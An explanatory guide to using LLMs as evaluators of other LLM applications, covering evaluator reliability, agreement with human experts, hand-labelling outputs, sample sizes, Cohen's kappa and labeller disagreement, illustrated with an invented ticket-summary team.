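# Using an LLM to evaluate LLM outputs: labelling data, validating the evaluator and tuning its prompt

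## What an LLM evaluator is and why teams use one

An LLM evaluator is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades the output of another LLM application. Most research papers call it an "LLM judge". The application it grades, called the system under test, might answer customers' questions or summarise documents. Ordinary software tests rarely apply to such a system because it produces free text, and one input can have many good outputs. People can grade the outputs, but reading them is slow. An evaluator grades each output quickly, and its verdicts together give an estimate of how often the system gets things right. The estimate is useful only if the verdicts match those of people who know the subject.

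### One evaluator call

Suppose a company uses an LLM to summarise support tickets and wants to know whether the summaries are faithful, meaning that the ticket supports everything in them. For each summary, a short program fills a prompt template with the ticket, the summary and the criterion, and sends the completed prompt to a model. The model writes a critique that gives the reasons for its verdict, then the verdict, and the program stores both.

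| Part of the call | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | A ticket in which a customer reports paying twice in March and asks for a refund. A support agent replies that the billing team will look into it. |
| Output to grade | "The customer paid twice in March and received a refund." |
| Criterion | The summary passes if the ticket supports every statement in it. |
| Critique | The customer asks for a refund, but nothing in the ticket shows that the company has paid one. |
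| Verdict | Fail |

Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* includes a working prompt of this kind from the software company Honeycomb, whose Query Assistant turns a request in plain English into a database query. The prompt describes the query language, sets out guidelines and shows three earlier queries with an expert's critique and verdict on each. One of these queries responds to a request for the slowest trace (a record of a single request's path through a software system). The expert marked it as bad because it finds the longest duration without grouping the results by trace, so the user would get a number but no trace. The prompt ends with an instruction to write the critique before the verdict. A model generates text in order, so the verdict can depend on the critique only if the critique comes first. Yan's survey *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators* reproduces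 several much shorter prompts, which supply an article and one sentence from a summary and ask only whether the article supports the sentence.

The ticket evaluator grades one output at a time. A pairwise evaluator compares two outputs for the same input and picks the better one or declares a tie. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommends pass or fail for objective criteria such as faithfulness, and win, lose or tie for subjective ones such as concision. If two summaries both contain false statements, a comparison can still produce a winner without telling the team whether either summary is fit to use.

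Comparing answers in pairs also has drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems; forty versions of a prompt would make 780 pairs. The order of the answers can change the result too. When they showed three models pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They recommend running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer wins both times.

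Either kind of evaluator can also receive a reference answer, an example of a correct output. A reference helps most where the model is likely to get the answer wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders, and with the plain prompt it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and was then given its solution as a reference, the count fell to 3. The ticket evaluator doesn't need a reference because the ticket contains the evidence. To supply one, somebody would have to write a good summary of every ticket, which is more work than grading the existing summary.

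### Why matching words is not enough

Older automatic metrics always need a reference because they only compare texts. Exact match passes an output only if it is identical to the reference. BLEU measures what share of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and ROUGE measures a similar overlap for summaries. Suppose the reference for the ticket above is "The customer paid twice in March and wants a refund". The false summary in the table shares nine of its ten words with this reference, while a faithful summary, "March bill went through two times; user asks for money back", shares one of its eleven. Exact match rejects both summaries, and word overlap scores the false one higher.

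*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, noting that valid answers to an open-ended request may differ greatly in wording and that overlap may not capture factual correctness. The problem is worse in some languages. In *BALSAM* (2025), a set of tests for Arabic models, the Arabic for "book" does not match "the book" because Arabic attaches the article to the noun. Across *BALSAM*'s task categories, overlap scores tracked human judgments unevenly and, on average, weakly, while an LLM judge's scores tracked them closely in every category.

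Word overlap works when the right answer is a name. Many answers in *CUS-QA* (2025), a collection of questions about local knowledge, are names. BLEU and ROUGE ranked systems on it much as people did, with correlations above 0.85 on the text questions. LLM judges were still better at grading individual answers.

### Whether evaluators agree with people

The best-known evidence for LLM evaluators comes from the same 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to vote on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two models were close in quality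 to nearly 100% when one was far better. When a team compares two versions of its own prompt, agreement will usually be near the low end of that range, because the versions differ little.

Later work has found that many studies compare evaluators and people unfairly. They score the evaluator against the median of several people's ratings, but score the people against one another. The median smooths out individual errors, so it is easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each person with the median of the other raters. On one set of ratings of how readable code is, the model Mistral Large had seemed to beat people by 0.28 to 0.23 (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Under the matched comparison, people scored 0.40, although with only 124 pieces of code that gap could be random variation. The evidence is stronger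 for newer models. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly below the human baseline in each of nine overall comparisons on software tasks. He and colleagues reused prompts from earlier studies without adapting them, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

Agreement also depends on which people a study asks, so anyone claiming that an evaluator "agrees with humans" should specify which humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used one model to score 1,600 news summaries that both three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. Depending on which quality was rated, the model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random, yet the experts' ratings predicted theirs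 no better than the model's scores did. The cause of this split is still uncertain, because the study used a single dataset and the experts had a second round in which they saw each other's scores.

The criterion matters at least as much. On a narrow three-way grading task in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same label as human annotators 90% to 93% of the time. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between experts, but it fell short of the experts on soundness. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (again with 0 as chance) across 21 aspects of the same task. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment with experts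 in many settings, with large differences by task, grading instructions and model.

One of the less encouraging medical results comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems. Three LLMs repeated the comparison. They generally chose the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'. With only four systems to rank, a single swap can change the correlation a lot, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

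Even high agreement does not guarantee a correct score. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys and three LLMs applied specific yes-or-no criteria to legal research. The LLMs matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.5% to 87.4% of items, while the attorneys matched one another on 83.4%. The LLMs' higher figure may partly reflect pooling, since they were again compared with a majority and the attorneys with individuals. Yet the attorneys' majority passed 67.7% of the items and the strictest LLM passed only 60.7%, so a team relying on that LLM would have scored its system seven points too low.

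### The argument from scale

Despite this uneven agreement, teams use evaluators because they have so many outputs to grade. A team improving an LLM application keeps changing its prompt, model or method of retrieving documents. Any change can fix some outputs and break others, so the team has to grade a new batch each time. If the ticket team makes 40 changes and grades 200 summaries on three criteria after each one, it needs 40 × 200 × 3 = 24,000 verdicts. At one minute each, they would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

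One minute per verdict is a reasonable guess. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five qualities. If a person needed that long to read a summary and grade it on all three criteria, the 8,000 summaries would take about 280 hours. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the total time. At a minute per verdict, each change would need ten hours of grading before anyone knew whether it had helped, whereas an evaluator can grade hundreds of outputs in minutes.

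Yan describes a team that spent about four weeks building its evaluation harness, the software that runs its evaluators over each batch of outputs and adds up the results. That time included defining criteria, collecting human labels (people's verdicts on individual outputs) and adjusting the evaluators to match them. Stakeholders worried at first that this work was a distraction from the product. In the next two weeks the team ran dozens of experiments with different models, prompts and retrieval settings, and it ran a few hundred more over the following months. Yan believes this would have been impossible if people had had to grade the outputs after every change. This is one anecdote about an unnamed team, with no comparison group, but a rough calculation supports his claim. At one minute per output, grading two dozen experiments with 200 outputs each on a single criterion would take one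 person 80 hours, or two full working weeks. The team still needed human labels, and whether evaluators reduce that need depends on how accurate they are.

### When a team does not need an evaluator

Some properties are easier to check with ordinary code. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar give the example of an assistant that manages a user's contacts. To test whether it creates a contact on request, a program can make the request and then check that the database contains exactly one matching record. This check needs no human labels. The ticket team could also use code to confirm that a summary stays under a word limit, or that every order number in it appears in the ticket. Husain and Shankar say that an LLM evaluator requires more than 100 labelled examples plus weekly maintenance, and they advise teams to use one only for failures that persist after they have fixed the obvious gaps in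 their prompts.

Small projects may not need an LLM evaluator either. Husain describes a developer who is also an expert in the subject, already has the data and can read enough of it in a few hours. Judging 200 summaries on one criterion, at one minute each, takes three hours and twenty minutes. If the developer expects to do that only once or twice, building an evaluator would take longer than reading the summaries.

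### Why an untested evaluator proves nothing

An evaluator is itself an LLM with a prompt, so the team has no more reason to trust it unchecked than to trust the system under test. Its verdicts can change when its prompt is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. In a small test of older models, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same comparisons under two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much larger test, with 25 models and 880 items, and accounted for models disagreeing with themselves even when the prompt stays the same. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, though by a practically meaningful amount on only two.

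An evaluator's verdicts may also depend little on its grading criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping the medical conversations and answers the same. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. A small LLM wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them only qualitatively, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

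The score an evaluator produces shows none of this. Yan's survey describes an early evaluator, built on GPT-3.5, that correctly passed more than 95% of faithful summaries but caught only 30% to 60% of unfaithful ones. Suppose 40 of 100 ticket summaries are unfaithful, and an evaluator passes 95% of the faithful ones and catches 30% of the unfaithful ones. It will pass 57 faithful summaries and 28 unfaithful ones, so the team will see a pass rate of 85% when only 60% are faithful. Running the evaluator again would not expose the error, because it can make the same mistakes every time. To find the error, the team needs to compare the evaluator's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same summaries. Many teams skip this check. Of the 49 medical studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 involved no human evaluators.

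## Labelling the first outputs by hand

Checking an evaluator requires outputs that a person has already graded. The ticket team and all its numbers are invented, but it collects these labels by following the published advice of Husain, Shankar and Yan.

### Collecting the labels

The team begins with a sample of its system's summaries of real tickets. Random sampling is a good start because it can turn up problems nobody expected, although a small batch may miss rare ones. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar also suggest grouping outputs by content and drawing some from each group. The team might make sure its sample includes billing disputes, login problems and long threads in which several agents replied.

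The team then chooses a labeller. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends the person whose judgment matters most to the product's success, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. It warns developers against doing the labelling themselves unless they are the experts. The head of customer support would suit the ticket team, since she knows what an agent needs when taking over someone else's ticket. A single labeller applies one standard, and the team can put off deciding what to do when labellers disagree. Husain and Shankar advise against outsourcing the work, partly because a team learns how its product fails by reading the failures.

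The labeller needs enough context to judge each output, preferably on one screen. For a summary, this means the whole ticket, including the date of each message. Without the dates, she couldn't tell whether "yesterday" in the ticket matches "3 March" in the summary. Other applications need more, such as the customer's subscription or the stock level at the time of the request. A spreadsheet with columns for the input, the output, the extra context and the label is enough to start with. Husain and Shankar prefer a small purpose-built program with keyboard shortcuts. They believe, though they haven't measured it, that teams with one work about ten times faster. AI coding tools have made such programs easy to build.

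For each summary the labeller records pass or fail and writes a critique. Husain wants critiques that a new employee could understand, and finds that most people write too little. Detailed critiques can also serve later as demonstrations in the evaluator's prompt. Here are two from the ticket team:

| Ticket | Summary | Verdict | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer wants to cancel her subscription. The agent asks whether she wants to stop now or at the end of the billing period. She chooses the end of the period, 30 June. | "The customer cancelled her subscription with immediate effect." | Fail | The customer chose to keep her access until 30 June, so the summary contradicts her reply. An agent who relied on it might cut off access that she has paid for. |
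| A customer can't log in after changing phones. The agent resets his login codes and he confirms that he can get in. He also asks about a tablet app, and the agent replies that there isn't one. | "The customer could not log in after changing phones. The agent reset his login codes, which solved the problem." | Pass | The ticket supports both sentences, including the customer's confirmation. The summary leaves out his question about a tablet app, but an omission doesn't make any of its statements false. |

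In the critique of the login summary, the labeller explains why the summary passes despite a visible omission. Someone who saw only the "pass" label could not tell whether the labeller had accepted the omission or missed it.

While reading, the labeller should note anything that makes the product worse, even if the model isn't to blame, and work out the causes later. She then groups similar notes, which gives the team a list of the ways its system fails. Some of these failures need no evaluator. For example, if summaries omit the last reply because a program cuts off long tickets, the team should fix the program and draw a new sample.

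An LLM can help by searching unread outputs for more cases of a known failure. Husain and Shankar advise labelling at least 30 outputs without this help first, because early suggestions can bias the labeller. After that, they advise checking every suggestion. The labeller stops when she finds no new kinds of failure in new outputs and no longer needs to revise her descriptions of the existing ones.

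### Why the labels come before the criteria

The labeller needs a question to answer, in this case whether the ticket supports the summary. But Yan's *AlignEval* (2024), which introduces a labelling app of the same name, argues that teams who write detailed criteria before looking at outputs waste effort checking for defects that hardly ever occur, such as spelling mistakes, or demanding things that the technology can't yet do. Husain and Shankar add that reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it.

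The main evidence for this advice comes from *Who Validates the Validators?*, in which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool called EvalGen and watched developers use it. EvalGen gives GPT-4 the prompt of the system under test, and GPT-4 proposes pass-or-fail criteria in plain English, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, each either a Python function or a prompt for an LLM evaluator. While the checks run, the user grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those grades.

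At the end, the user sees two figures for the whole set of checks. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. The researchers combine the two into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and (1 − false failure rate):

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

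The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that writes both criteria and checks without consulting the user. GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted information from 84 doctor-patient conversations and wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products, and two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task, plus criteria the researchers had chosen.

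| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the medical task, EvalGen matched SPADE with fewer checks, and on the product task it caught 50% more bad descriptions. One of SPADE's product checks searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used an LLM evaluator to check that the whole description was positive. These results modestly support letting people choose the criteria, but the comparison covered only two tasks, and EvalGen's designers chose the criteria. The two tools also select their checks differently, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. EvalGen's checks still rejected 39% of the good product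 descriptions.

The researchers then recruited nine practitioners who had built LLM products. The system under test picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks while thinking aloud. Six began by asking EvalGen for criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking, and two graded outputs first. Both who graded first found it useful, and one discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with criteria told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well the final checks matched their grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

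The ratings were low mainly because participants were unsure of their own criteria. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out what they wanted by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether an output could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike".

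Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. But one twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades.

The ticket team would have the same problem. Suppose an agent writes "I'll pass this to billing" and the summary reads "Billing is investigating". Few people would think of a rule for this in advance. Once the labeller decides that this summary fails, she has to recheck the ones she has already passed.

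Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people happen to see. A 40-minute session is too short to establish that. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues observed 12 practitioners correcting an LLM's scores for essays, job applicants and other material. These practitioners also discovered their criteria as they went along. The two studies share three authors and both used short sessions, so the second is only partly independent support.

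Some changes of mind may be inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, although the importance the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. An LLM evaluator tuned to the first ratings chose new ideas for the second round, but its apparent improvement disappeared once the study adjusted for the shift in ratings of the repeated idea. Research ideas are much harder to judge than the faithfulness of a short summary, so the ticket team can expect steadier labels. It should still regrade its early outputs whenever a criterion changes, or the labels will mix two standards.

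### Pass or fail, or a score

Yan and Husain both want labellers to choose between pass and fail instead of giving a score from 1 to 5. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan reports that labellers disagree on scores even with detailed instructions, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subtle. Managers sometimes ask for scores so that they can move the pass mark later, but in Yan's experience they never do, and they end up asking for a pass rate. Husain objects that nobody knows what to do about a 3. Choosing between pass and fail makes a labeller decide what is good enough, which she can avoid on a scale by giving a middle score. Husain and Shankar suggest tracking gradual progress with separate checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears, instead of one score for accuracy.

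They also argue that teams need larger samples to detect a difference in scores than in two-category labels, but this is doubtful as a general rule. If labellers use the scale consistently, reducing their scores to two categories loses information, so the team will usually need more outputs to detect the same improvement.

Research on rating scales supports scores more than Yan and Husain do. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people graded text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In its own experiment, 12 graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items on three scales. The average scores of the two groups agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on a scale of 0 to 10. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten LLMs rated the sentiment and toxicity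 of sentences. After conversion to a seven-point range, the average error was 0.44 points on the finer scales and 0.55 on the coarser ones. Neither study compared scores with pass-or-fail labels on the same task. Both also averaged the ratings of at least ten people, which hides the disagreements that worry Yan.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compared graded and binary labels from LLMs judging whether texts were relevant to a search. The LLMs agreed with people less on graded labels than on binary ones, though partly because more levels leave more room to disagree. But they overrated texts less often when their graded labels were converted to binary ones than when they gave binary labels directly.

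A score is therefore useful when the quality being judged comes in degrees, as toxicity does, and when several people rate each output. It also distinguishes a slight error from a dangerous one. Pass or fail is simpler for a single expert checking whether summaries are faithful, and the expert can use the critique to record how serious an error is.

To judge concision, the labeller compares the current system's summary of a ticket with one from a proposed version, and marks the new summary as a win, a loss or a tie. Pass or fail works badly here because few people could say how short a summary must be to pass. Yan recommends allowing ties. If the labeller has to pick a winner between two nearly identical summaries, the choice adds noise, and the team doesn't learn that the difference is too small to matter.

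### How many outputs to label

To discover how a system fails, Husain starts with about 30 outputs and continues until no new kinds of failure appear, while the more recent advice in *AI Evals* is to review at least 100. If a kind of failure affects 5% of outputs, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 100 has a 99% chance. For a failure that affects 1% of outputs, the chances are only 26% and 63%. A labeller can therefore stop finding new kinds of failure without having seen the rare ones.

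Testing an evaluator takes more labels. In *AlignEval*, Yan considered 20 too few and suggested labelling 50 to 100 outputs before writing criteria. Yan's later *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more outputs. Husain and Shankar ask for 100 to 200 labelled outputs for each kind of failure that gets its own evaluator. The team will later divide these outputs into separate sets, and Husain and Shankar would like 30 to 50 failures in each of the two largest. Together, those two sets would hold 60 to 100 failures, which is close to Yan's later figure.

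Failures are scarce because a system good enough to release gets most of its outputs right, but they are what the team most needs the evaluator to catch. Suppose a team labels 300 outputs and finds five failures. An evaluator that catches four of them has a catch rate of 80%, and one that catches three has a rate of 60%, so a single output changes the rate by 20 percentage points. The 295 passes don't make the catch rate more precise, because they show only how often the evaluator rejects good outputs.

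### Finding enough failures

A random sample from production contains the failures users see, in roughly their true proportions, but it may not contain many. If one ticket summary in ten were unfaithful, the labeller would have to read about 1,600 summaries to find 160 failures. At a minute each, that would take nearly 27 hours.

Yan's solution is to give the same inputs to a smaller, weaker model, which makes genuine mistakes, for example with long documents. However, these mistakes may not be representative. In a survey of tests for hallucinations (statements that an LLM makes up), Belikova and Rykov (*Mycelium*, 2026) discuss collections of errors that researchers obtained by making a model's task harder, for instance by withholding a document that it needed. Such collections contain too many of the errors that go with that particular difficulty. Similarly, a weaker model might confuse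 two customers in a long thread, while the production model makes only subtler errors such as "Billing is investigating".

A team can also create defects by asking a strong LLM to insert errors into good outputs. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses inserted errors to test hallucination detectors, on the grounds that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. With an inserted error, the team already knows exactly which words are wrong. Yan distrusts synthetic defects because they tend to be either more blatant or more subtle than real ones, so an evaluator tuned on them may miss the failures that affect users. Belikova and Rykov also warn that good results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. A team with no other examples can start with synthetic defects, but it should add real failures as soon as it has them.

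Synthetic user inputs don't have this problem. Husain has an LLM write the users' requests, such as an impatient message about an order number that doesn't exist, and then runs them through the real system. Any failure in the response is therefore the system's own. To get variety, the team lists the product's features, the situations it must handle and the types of user, and asks the LLM for a request for each combination. For the ticket team, the LLM would write tickets, the system would summarise them and the head of support would label the summaries. Husain considers synthetic inputs a good starting point, though not as good as real ones. *AI Evals* adds that they can't show how common a failure is, and that they are unreliable for specialised material such as medical records.

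Once the team has even a rough evaluator, they can run it on unlabelled outputs and send the labeller the ones that fail. If half of those really are failures, she needs to read only 320 summaries to find 160 failures. Shankar and colleagues tested a related idea with EvalGen, using 16 grades per trial. When they chose outputs to grade by how likely each was to be bad, the resulting checks matched the full set of grades better than when they chose at random. Random choice also gave very uneven results.

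An evaluator used to pick outputs for labelling finds mostly the failures it can already detect. If the team then tests a similar evaluator on those failures alone, the team will overestimate how many failures that evaluator catches. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random outputs in every batch.

The ticket team combines a random sample of production summaries with summaries from a weaker model and summaries that an early evaluator flagged. The resulting set has 400 labelled summaries, of which 160 fail and 240 pass. Because the team deliberately over-represented failures, the 40% failure rate in this set is not an estimate of how often the system fails in production.

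An artificial failure rate can also affect an evaluator's verdicts. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), detectors fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples tended to flag hallucinations at about the rate found in their training data, even when the tested outputs had a different rate. The ticket team plans to prompt a model rather than train one, so the effect may be weaker. The team should still record where each summary came from, so that it can separate the random production sample from the rest.

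## What to do when human labellers disagree

The head of support labelled all 400 summaries herself, so the team doesn't know whether a colleague would give the same verdicts, or whether she would on a second reading. The team is about to treat every mismatch between the evaluator and her labels as the evaluator's mistake. If some of her labels are arbitrary, the evaluator can match them only by luck, and no change to its prompt will help. If all her labels were coin flips, every evaluator would agree with about half of them, and the team could not tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

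To find out how reproducible the labels are, the team asks an experienced support agent to label 100 of the summaries without seeing the existing verdicts.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

| | Agent: pass | Agent: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of support: pass | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Head of support: fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 80 summaries. They would have agreed on some of these even if neither had read them, and Cohen's kappa removes that part:

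kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if they gave verdicts at random while keeping their own pass rates. Here both would pass the same summary 0.60 × 0.64 = 38.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4% of the time, a total of 52.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.528) ÷ (1 − 0.528), or about 0.58. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more labellers.

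Guides differ on whether the ticket team's kappa of 0.58 is good. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan describes 0.4 to 0.6 as substantial agreement and anything above 0.7 as excellent. Google's guide for web developers, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, rates anything below 0.60 as poor and recommends reaching 0.61 before going on to the evaluator. Yan is describing agreement between an evaluator and people, while the Google guide is describing agreement among people, but neither explains its choice of boundaries. Kappa from a small sample is also too imprecise for a strict threshold. With 100 summaries, the margin of error on the team's kappa is about 0.17 either way, so the true value could easily be on either side of 0.61. The Google guide suggests labelling only 30 to 50 samples, which makes the margin even wider.

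Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Two labellers who agree on 90% of outputs have a kappa of 0.80 if each marks half the outputs as failures, but only 0.44 if each marks one in ten. The kappa from the team's failure-rich set is therefore not comparable with one from ordinary production data. The team will learn more by reading the 20 summaries on which the labellers disagreed.

### Slips and vague criteria

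Some disagreements will be slips. Yan reports from experience, without a study behind the figure, that people can miss as many as half of the defects once they are tired from reading hundreds of outputs. Even a smaller miss rate would distort a test of the evaluator. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries are unfaithful and a tired labeller marks only 20 of them as failures. A perfect evaluator would fail all 40, but the team would count 20 of those verdicts as false alarms and conclude that the evaluator rejects a quarter of the 80 summaries labelled good.

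Shorter labelling sessions should help, and so does relabelling a sample. Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the data a week later without seeing the first verdicts. For the ticket team that means 40 summaries, or about 40 minutes' work. The guide treats inconsistency as a sign of an unstable criterion, though fatigue would produce it too. The labeller's critiques help to distinguish the two causes. If she rereads her old critique and sees at once that she overlooked a date, she made a slip. Relabelling won't catch a rule that she misunderstands in the same way every time. The team will find some wrong labels only later, when it tunes the evaluator's prompt.

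The same guide recommends having an LLM draft the labels for experts to correct, because checking is faster than judging from scratch. A team shouldn't do this with labels it uses to measure agreement, because two people who both accept the LLM's suggestion will agree whether or not the suggestion was right.

Other disagreements come from a vague criterion. A customer writes "I may have to look elsewhere", and the summary reads "The customer is threatening to leave". The head of support fails it for exaggerating, and the support agent passes it as a fair paraphrase. Both have read carefully, but nobody has told them how much a paraphrase may differ from the customer's words.

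Husain and Shankar recommend in *AI Evals* that people label independently before any discussion. They then meet to work out which part of the criterion caused each disagreement and what rule would have settled it. The ticket team might add a rule that a summary must not overstate what the customer said. The labellers regrade the summaries that the new rule affects, and if they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason. Writing the rule down also helps to contain criteria drift, since a written rule is harder to change without noticing. To check that the rule works, the labellers need to grade fresh summaries, because on the old ones they will agree partly from remembering the discussion.

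### When both verdicts are reasonable

Labelling rules can't settle every disagreement. Suppose a customer with both an open order and a subscription writes "Please cancel it", and the summary reads "The customer wants to cancel her order". One labeller passes the summary because it's the natural reading. Another fails it because the ticket doesn't show what "it" refers to. Each might accept that the other's verdict is also reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that it can lead a team to choose the wrong evaluator.

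The problem arises when labellers have to pick a single verdict. Suppose the ticket team compares two evaluators on 100 summaries, of which 20 are borderline in this sense, and that people who must choose give the borderline ones the benefit of the doubt:

| Summaries | People's choice | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clear passes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 clear failures | Fail | Fail | Fail on 10, pass on 10 |
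| 20 borderline | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Agreement with people | | 80% | 90% |

Evaluator B looks better, although it misses half of the clear failures. Evaluator A differs from the labellers only on summaries where they would have accepted either verdict. If the team later decides to hold back every summary that might be wrong, A will hold back all 40 and B only 10.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and evaluators for every verdict they consider reasonable, called a response set. If eight of ten people accept "pass" and five accept "fail", the human ratings for that output are 0.8 and 0.5. Running the evaluator several times gives a matching pair of numbers, and the team averages the squared differences over all the outputs. Whoever uses the evaluator can then decide how to treat borderline cases. They also prove that many different patterns of response sets could produce the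 same single verdicts, unless the instructions say what to do when more than one verdict applies.

The simplest remedy is therefore to add a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Husain objects that middle scores let a labeller avoid deciding, and a "maybe" option could do the same. The ticket team can guard against this by requiring labellers who choose "maybe" to argue for each verdict in a critique.

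To measure how much single verdicts worsen the choice of evaluator, the researchers tested nine commercial LLMs as evaluators on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They chose the best evaluator by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had a given property. Evaluators chosen by agreement on single verdicts did up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

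An earlier version of the paper tested eight LLMs. Mistral Small was the best evaluator for toxicity, although it ranked seventh when the researchers compared single verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on that comparison, but its blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The LLMs also differed in how they resolved borderline cases. On one fluency test, the chance that an LLM that chose the negative verdict would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the LLM.

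A large gap in these experiments is that nobody collected response sets from people. The existing datasets held only single verdicts, so the researchers modelled what people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions based on how the LLMs behaved. They also assumed that people resolve borderline cases in the same way throughout a task. The mechanism is convincing, but the 31% shows what could happen, and the problem may be smaller with real labellers.

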